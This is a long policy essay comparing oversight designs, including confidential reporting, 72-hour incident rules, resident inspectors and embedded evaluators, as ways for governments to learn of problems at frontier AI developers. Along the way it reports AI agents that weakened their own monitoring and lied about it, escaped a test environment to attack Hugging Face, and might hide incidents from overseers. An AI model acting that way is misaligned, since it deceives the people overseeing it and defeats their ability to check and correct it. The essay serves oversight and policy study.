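A minister who suspects a problem at a state laboratory can send in inspectors, replace the director or cut the budget. To make a private company cooperate, officials need a law, a contract or a credible threat. The company can also object that answering their questions would reveal trade secrets to competitors, and it can sue the government.

Dangerous germs and reactors leave physical traces. Meselson's team reconstructed the Sverdlovsk release thirteen years later from graves, addresses and wind records. But an AI agent can copy a confidential file without making anyone ill or moving the original. Outsiders can see a large data centre and estimate its electricity use. From that they can work out roughly how much computing is going on there, but very little about what the models are doing.

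AI also changes faster than weapons did. Sandia's warning took more than fourteen years to reach an energy secretary, but it was still worth acting on because many of the same bombs were in service. A warning about an AI model could be out of date within a year. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that o1, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 2% of the problems in a very hard mathematics test, and that its successor, o3, solved 25% only months later. An inspector who had carefully examined o1 would have had a poor idea of what o3 could do.

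The most unusual difficulty is that AI agents now produce some of the evidence an overseer would rely on. They write much of the companies' code, and in one of OpenAI's published cases an agent weakened its own monitoring and then falsely denied it. Dugway's anthrax test results were also wrong, but people produced them. If an agent under investigation can edit the logs, an overseer can't use them as independent evidence to check its account. Wouter Basson's superiors had a similar problem because they all relied on him for information.

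### Experts on both sides

Officials can use a company's records only if they understand them. *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes California's approach under SB 53. The state trusts the companies, "which hold much of the relevant technical expertise", to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies are then supposed to check the companies' claims, so they need experts of their own.

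The report's author notes show how small the supply of such people is. Of the eighteen writers and advisers listed, Michael Chen, who did the work at the University of Oxford, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports. Two others have joined companies that have to file those reports: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar moved from the Carnegie Endowment to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, moved from the Foundation for American Innovation to OpenAI.

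There is no sign that these moves influenced the report, which discloses them. Eighteen people are also too few to establish a trend. California has probably gained from hiring someone who helped work out how its law should operate, and a government that refused to employ anyone with ties to the industry would have very few candidates.

An official who hopes to work for a developer one day has a reason not to annoy it. One who used to work there knows where the company keeps its embarrassing results, but may also share its assumptions. Don Cotter had spent years as a manager at Sandia, but this did not make him more willing to accept its warnings when he worked at the Pentagon.

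### What Congress knew about the atomic bomb

If governments can't learn enough about AI companies from outside, they could run AI development themselves. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons notes. The original Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, belonged entirely to the American government, but most of the country's elected politicians knew almost nothing about it.

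*The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) reports that, contrary to myth, some members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and a few colleagues briefed seven congressional leaders from both parties, out of 531 members. The leaders agreed to hide the money in the Army's budget, mostly under "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production", and told a few members of the appropriations committee not to question it. One senator later recalled that when General George Marshall asked a committee for a billion dollars without saying what it was for, the committee asked whether that would be enough.

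Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* says that Congress authorised $800 million for the bomb in 1944 without realising it, and nearly every member who voted was indeed unaware of what the money was for.

By early 1945 some members of Congress were losing patience. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, had to ask Congress for the money, and he described the problem to Stimson on 25 February in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945). The project employed 120,000 people and had cost $1.2 billion, so members kept hearing about it from voters. The War Department had already refused to let a Senate committee visit the site at Pasco, Washington. Representative Engel, who sat on the subcommittee for military spending, was threatening to demand an investigation.

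Patterson met Engel and two colleagues and told them that he himself "did not know the nature of it", but that excellent scientists and companies were in charge. He suggested to Stimson that they show Engel rough figures for land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also proposed letting two senators and two representatives make a general visit.

The voters' complaints worked as a fire alarm, but only for things outsiders could see. Voters had noticed expensive housing and heard rumours of waste, so members of Congress asked about those. None of them could ask what the bomb would do or whether the work was safe. Congress could easily end up in the same position with a secret AI project, debating its electricity costs because members knew nothing about the models.

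Senator Harry Truman chaired the committee that wanted to visit Pasco. Stimson declined to answer his questions, and Truman accepted this, which the Atomic Heritage Foundation attributes to Stimson's high reputation in Congress. Truman became vice-president in January 1945 and still heard nothing about the atomic programme. The office alone doesn't explain this, since *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records that his predecessor, Henry Wallace, attended a meeting of the programme's top policy group in December 1941.

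Truman became president on 12 April 1945, when Franklin Roosevelt died. Stimson mentioned the project to him soon afterwards but did not explain it fully. On 24 April, in *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* (1945), Stimson asked for a meeting on "a highly secret matter" that he thought the president ought to know about "without much further delay".

Even then Truman's information had gaps. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Will Thomas in an interview that Truman did not get a detailed briefing on how the military would use the bomb. Wellerstein relies partly on Truman's journal, where Truman wrote that soldiers and sailors were the target, "not women and children". According to the broadcaster WGBH, some of the project's scientists wanted to demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan, but officials denied them a meeting and Truman never learned of their reservations. The Energy Department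 later asked whether Roosevelt or Truman had approved the first test explosion. In *Who Approved the Trinity Test*, Anders (1988) found no sign in the existing histories that the question of approval had reached either president.

The project's managers had a serious reason for secrecy, since they feared Germany would build a bomb first. Roosevelt knew about the project, the congressional leaders consented to the arrangement, and Congress took back its usual powers within months of the war's end. But the secrecy worked much better against Congress than against the Soviet Union, whose spies had penetrated the project.

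### Would a state-run AI project keep leaders better informed?

Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) reported in June that American officials were considering public stakes in AI companies, a milder step than a takeover. A stake might bring the government some of the information shareholders receive, but it would also give the government a reason to want the company's value to rise. The Cairo Review calls formal nationalisation unlikely for now and predicts that the companies will stay private under growing state control. It lists "loss of visibility", such as regulators learning of a major training run too late, among the events that could push Washington further.

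A state-run project would have advantages for oversight. Officials could read the logs without negotiating over trade secrets, and they could order tests or stop the work. The president would probably hear more from such a project than from a private company today.

But the government would lose many of the outsiders who now notice problems. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that with a single project, fewer people would have both the skill and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. Suppose three rival companies each have a one-in-five chance of noticing and reporting a dangerous fault in a released model. If they act independently, at least one reports it about 49% of the time ($1 - 0.8^3 \approx 0.49$). If they merged into one project, no rival would be left to report it. The government would also become the developer, the main customer and the judge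 of whether the work was safe, as the Energy Department was at Savannah River.

Forethought leans against a single project, mainly because such a project would concentrate power, but stresses that it is very unsure. A project could have built-in checks, but the government could abandon them more easily than a company can escape its competitors. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* argues that a project shared between democracies would be safer from concentration of power, because each partner would probably insist on checks against the others. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes all state control and notes that every major communications technology has prompted similar demands.

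Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should run such a project, but proposes how information could move inside one. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased the computing power behind a model by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Staff who disagreed with a decision could use a dissent channel that had to resolve their complaint, and someone else would speak for them to keep them anonymous. Robert Peurifoy had no such channel at Sandia. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of a new model.

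For emergencies, the plan borrows from CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A fast line like this would help once somebody had decided the news was urgent, but the CDC's influenza team leader never made that decision.

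Reports of dangerous abilities would go to the board, selected executive branch officials, the internal auditors and a risk-monitoring team. Congress would create the board but is not listed as a recipient.

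## Which forms of oversight would let a government know?

Airlines, nuclear power stations and the American weapons plants have worked for more than thirty years under arrangements meant to bring bad news to the government. Each arrangement fixes a different step in the reporting chain. Most of the AI proposals of 2026 resemble one of these arrangements but usually lack an important part of it.

### Reports that do not cost the reporter

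In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood their clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

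The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report their mistakes and promised not to punish them. Pilots were wary, because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the reports to the space agency NASA, which had no power over pilots.

A pilot, controller or mechanic who writes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System gives their name so NASA's analysts can call with questions. The analysts then send the name back and keep only an anonymous version of the report. If the hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA.

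A pilot who reports a mistake also gets limited immunity. If the FAA hears of the mistake from somebody else, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. To qualify, the pilot must have reported within ten days, must not have broken the rule deliberately, and must have had no violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents. In the simple model of a laboratory's choice, immunity of this kind lowers $R$, what the laboratory loses by reporting, without excusing recklessness.

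NASA receives about 100,000 reports in a typical year and says it has never revealed the identity of anyone who filed one. Airline travel has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and warning instruments also improved, so it's hard to say how much the reports contributed.

NASA's reporting system for pilots would have suited the leader of the CDC's influenza team, who did not report the accident because it did not seem to meet the definition of a reportable one. Pilots can write to NASA without settling that question first. The system would not have helped at Dugway, where nobody had noticed a mistake to report.

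A confidential reporting system like NASA's would also be harder to run for AI. A pilot who files a report is hard to identify among many thousands of others, but only about five companies train the most capable models. Even if a report named nobody, anyone in the industry could probably guess which company had lost control of an unreleased model.

### Seventy-two hours to tell Washington

The main federal bill on AI incidents, the FRONTIER Act, relies on a legal duty instead of immunity. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its five original cosponsors include members of both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

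The federal bill would require any company that trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no injury or damage: a model deceiving its developer, unauthorised access to a model's weights, and loss of control of a model. California's law also covers deception, but it counts the other two only if somebody is killed or injured. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified under the federal bill, since OpenAI's models had escaped the environment meant to contain them. But the wording leaves some room for a company to argue that an escape from a test is not a loss of control.

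The reports could contain little detail. Until officials wrote fuller rules, a developer would have to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The bill gives officials no power to demand documents after they read a report. In aviation, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and can issue subpoenas, so the government doesn't have to rely on what pilots choose to tell NASA.

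Members of the public, including employees, could also send reports to the Commerce Department, but the bill doesn't protect employees whose company retaliates.

The bill would also require each of the very largest developers to retain a licensed verification organisation, which would have 72 hours to refer a catastrophic danger to the Commerce secretary. This check would not depend on the developer's own honesty. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days. The secretary would have the same emergency power over a smaller company that trained an equally dangerous model, but no outside organisation would have a duty to report the danger.

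The bill is not law. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Reports that are due when nothing has gone wrong

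Incident reports cover only what has gone wrong. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular reports on the models that companies use for their own sensitive work, such as writing training code or testing other models. The reports would also cover models that the public can use, because a model may have far more freedom inside the company that made it.

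A developer would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. The paper lists sixteen or so possible disclosures and picks out four questions that it considers useful and fairly cheap to answer:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
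- What safeguards surround the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

The question about human review is especially good because part of the answer is a number that officials can track over time. If a company reported 90% one quarter and 40% the next, officials would know to ask why, even if nothing had gone wrong yet. Kwon and Casper complained that regulators lack such a baseline.

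In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a similar duty for companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

Such reports could leak. A description of a company's monitoring would help a thief or a misbehaving model avoid it. News that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research could push its rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only a summary and sending the details to regulators or trusted evaluators through secure channels. That is sensible, though a government office holding details of every developer's safeguards would be an attractive target for spies.

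The paper does not estimate the cost. According to the paper, most of the work is likely to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models, with much less after that.

It also admits that outsiders would struggle to check the answers, but argues that developers have little incentive to mislead because a false written statement could be used against them later. The history of state laboratories gives less reason for confidence. Soviet officials made false written statements about biological weapons for years, and a written record deters lying only if somebody is likely to compare it with what happened.

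### Inspectors at the reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can make that comparison because some of its staff work at the reactors. It began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and extended the practice to every site after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Most sites have two resident inspectors.

Federal rules require the plant's operator to give resident inspectors an office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Workers may not warn each other that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. The inspectors visit the control room, watch safety tests and read the plant's own list of faults. They report to the NRC, which can fine the operator or shut the reactor.

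With a resident inspector on site, the government doesn't have to rely on managers who would prefer to keep quiet. When P-reactor at Savannah River failed to start as predicted in 1988, the government's field office learned of it 43 hours later. A resident inspector in the control room would have known that afternoon, but would still have had to recognise that the missed prediction was serious.

Resident inspectors were at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio throughout the years it took leaking acid to eat a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, but they did not find the damage. Workers discovered the hole, which was the size of a football, in March 2002. The acid had gone through more than six inches of steel, and only a thin stainless steel lining was holding back the cooling water. The operator had also given the NRC false information about its own checks of the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to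 pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

The NRC's headquarters did no better. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year for an inspection, because similar plants had cracks in the same place. But the agency let the plant run until February. Its inspector general later found that the cost of a shutdown to the operator had influenced the decision.

When an agency starts to serve the industry it regulates, people call it regulatory capture. The NRC has some defences against it. It normally moves resident inspectors to another site after seven years at most. It recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but a company cannot choose its inspector or offer the work to a cheaper one. Davis-Besse suggests these rules protect inspectors from capture better than they protect the managers who decide what to do with the inspectors' findings.

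### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to a private version of resident inspection, in which outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic with roughly an employee's access. On 15 October the company announced that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Six METR staff began working there, with company equipment and desks.

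The case for embedded evaluators is that most outside testing has come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders usually saw a finished model shortly before its release, while the Hugging Face attack came from models still in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the dates of the attack support it.

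There is also some evidence that insiders can find what a company has missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR has since examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single report.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, proposes requiring every frontier AI developer to have embedded evaluators. This requirement is one of five principles it outlines. Companies would also have to assess a new model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. The government could block a release, a training run or an internal deployment.

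A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei wants this mainly to slow progress, but it would also give evaluators time to examine a model before the company used it to build its successor.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the risk assessments, the testing and the evaluators. Lifland also supports the power to block models, but warns that officials will have to make disputed judgements because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature.

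An NRC resident works for the government and is there by law, while METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and publish their findings. A government would therefore learn what METR had seen at about the same time as everyone else. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may "not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

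OpenAI's version shows how easily a voluntary commitment can end up weaker than promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that they did not get the employee-level access Altman had promised.

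#### What the evaluators may publish

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It shows this material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions instead. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto what METR publishes. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

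Some power to redact is hard to avoid. Evaluators could limit the damage by stating publicly whenever a redaction affected their conclusions and showing the full text to a government official with the right clearance.

#### More records than anyone can read

Evaluators can't read everything, even with full access. OpenAI had to search billions of test and training runs to find the Medicare breach. If a share $f$ of all runs contains serious misconduct, an evaluator who reads $n$ runs at random has a chance of

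$$1-(1-f)^n$$

of seeing at least one. If misconduct occurs in one run in a million, reading 10,000 runs gives a chance of about 1%. Reaching 95% would take about three million.

Evaluators have to search for suspicious runs, probably with the help of AI, or start with the alarms raised by the company's own monitoring. Starting with the alarms is much easier, but the evaluators will then miss whatever the monitoring misses. Evaluators would still have been useful at OpenAI in June, when a monitoring tool flagged the agents and the staff on call decided that the test could continue, because an outsider might have asked for it to stop.

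### Who pays, and who gains?

Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, about twenty times the yearly budget of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

The companies can afford inspection, but it matters who pays the inspectors. Anthropic admits there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a damning report on a leading model could hurt that work. Charging every developer a fee like the NRC's, which they wouldn't control, would solve much of this problem.

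David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, raised a different suspicion in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, large companies ask for expensive rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them.

The suspicion is reasonable. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI also sought stricter rules in August, when it asked California to expand the safeguards in SB 53 (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026).

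But Amodei's November plan is unlikely to be an attempt to capture a regulator, because it would let officials stop Anthropic's own releases and training runs. Passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) show that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and courts to keep holding AI companies liable for harm even when they have complied with regulations. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. Congress could address most of the remaining worry by applying the heaviest duties only to the largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act does.

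Karpf and Sacks distrust Amodei for nearly opposite reasons. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, while Sacks told CBS News in September that safety was up to the developers, according to *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. If safety is left to the developers, the government will still know mainly what they choose to tell it. Neither critic gives a reason to think an inspector inside a company would learn less than an official outside it.

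The plan's prospects in Congress are uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

### A board that can look but not give orders

In 1988, after the scandal at Savannah River, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an outside body with access to the Energy Department's weapons plants but no authority to run them. The board has five seats for experts in nuclear safety, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. It can inspect the plants, question their staff and issue subpoenas, but it can't fine anyone or close a building.

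The board's influence comes from publicity. When it makes a formal recommendation, the energy secretary has to accept or reject it in public. If the board finds an imminent or severe danger, it must also tell the president. It keeps representatives at the main sites and publishes their regular reports. News from the plants can therefore also reach political leaders without passing through the department's field offices, where most of the news from Savannah River had stopped.

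In 1994, for example, the board warned that the department had left plutonium and other dangerous materials in unsafe conditions when it stopped making weapons. The department accepted the recommendation and began a long programme to stabilise the materials.

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which restricted what the board could see. It let officials withhold documents about decisions they had not yet made and required contractors to go through the department before answering the board's questions. It also treated the board's job as protecting people outside the plants, which left out many of the workers inside. The board objected that the order conflicted with the law.

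Congress settled the dispute in December 2019 by writing into law that the board should have "prompt and unfettered access". The department then revised its order, and in 2022 the two bodies signed an agreement on how to work together. Undoing the restrictions, which the department had imposed with an internal directive, had taken about nineteen months.

The board at least had a law for Congress to strengthen, whereas the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major computer intrusions, existed only by executive order. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating the Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. Most outside access to AI companies in 2026 is closer to the second board's position, because it depends on agreements and pledges.

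OpenAI's proposed federal framework also separates inspection from the power to give orders. CAISSI, the testing centre, would have to evaluate each new frontier model before release but could not block it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that a developer could also release a model if the evaluators missed their deadline. The requirement would therefore work only if the centre had enough staff and equipment to finish on time.

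An evaluator that can't block a release can still be useful if its findings are public and somebody has to respond to them. The nuclear safety board meets both conditions. But CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, so a company could ignore its advice without anyone outside the government noticing.

### Standards and shutdowns in California

California is moving towards direct control. In November 2026 the state published recommendations under which it would set the safety standards that companies now write for themselves. Independent organisations would test and verify models during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would report more kinds of incident and need a tested way to shut down their models. In an emergency,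 the state could order an immediate shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

Checking models during training would cover those that companies never release. The state's current law covers these only through the companies' own summaries. If the verifiers ran their own tests instead of checking paperwork, this would also help with the kind of problem found at Dugway, where staff followed procedures that did not work.

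These recommendations would have to be adopted by the legislature and a new governor, since Gavin Newsom leaves office in January 2027. California has already passed two laws that would help. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The state could remove a dishonest auditor from the register, but registering auditors won't produce enough people who understand frontier models.

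### Which designs need the developer to notice?

| Design | AI proposal that resembles it | Must the developer notice the failure first? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports with limited immunity | The FRONTIER Act's channel for the public, without the immunity | Yes, or at least one employee must |
| Incident reports with a deadline | The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule | Yes |
| Regular reports on internal use | Charnock and colleagues; Americans for Responsible Innovation | No, but the developer writes the report |
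| Resident inspectors | Amodei's embedded evaluators | No |
| An outside body with access but no command | OpenAI's proposed government tests | No |
| Independent verification at every stage | California's recommendations | No |

No reporting deadline would have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to find the Medicare breach. An inspector might have found it sooner, or might have missed it too.

A government gains more from using both kinds of design than from either alone, because it can compare the results. Suppose a company reports 40 incidents in a year, evaluators independently find 25, and 20 incidents appear on both lists. The company reported 20 of the 25 that the evaluators found, or 80%. If it reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 50 in total:

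$$\frac{40 \times 25}{20} = 50.$$

The two lists together contain 45 different incidents, so about five appear on neither list. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. A government could use such a comparison to begin to estimate how many incidents were concealed or overlooked, which historians of state laboratories can't count.

The estimate would be too low if the company and the evaluators tended to miss the same incidents, for example because an AI agent had hidden them from both. Even so, a sudden fall in the share of the evaluators' findings that the company had also reported would be a clear reason to investigate.

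### When the government already has the information

None of this helps if officials don't read what they receive. OpenAI's email about Medicare sat in a government inbox for almost 36 hours, and aviation has a much worse example.

In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport had come within about a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times, and in 85 of those cases they were much closer. The FAA already had access to this data but had not closed the helicopter route where the collision happened.

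Overseeing AI developers is easier in one respect, because there are few of them. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that with only about five leading developers, government staff could assess the models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. The staff would need funding, and the FRONTIER Act provides none for the Commerce Department office it would create to receive the incident reports.
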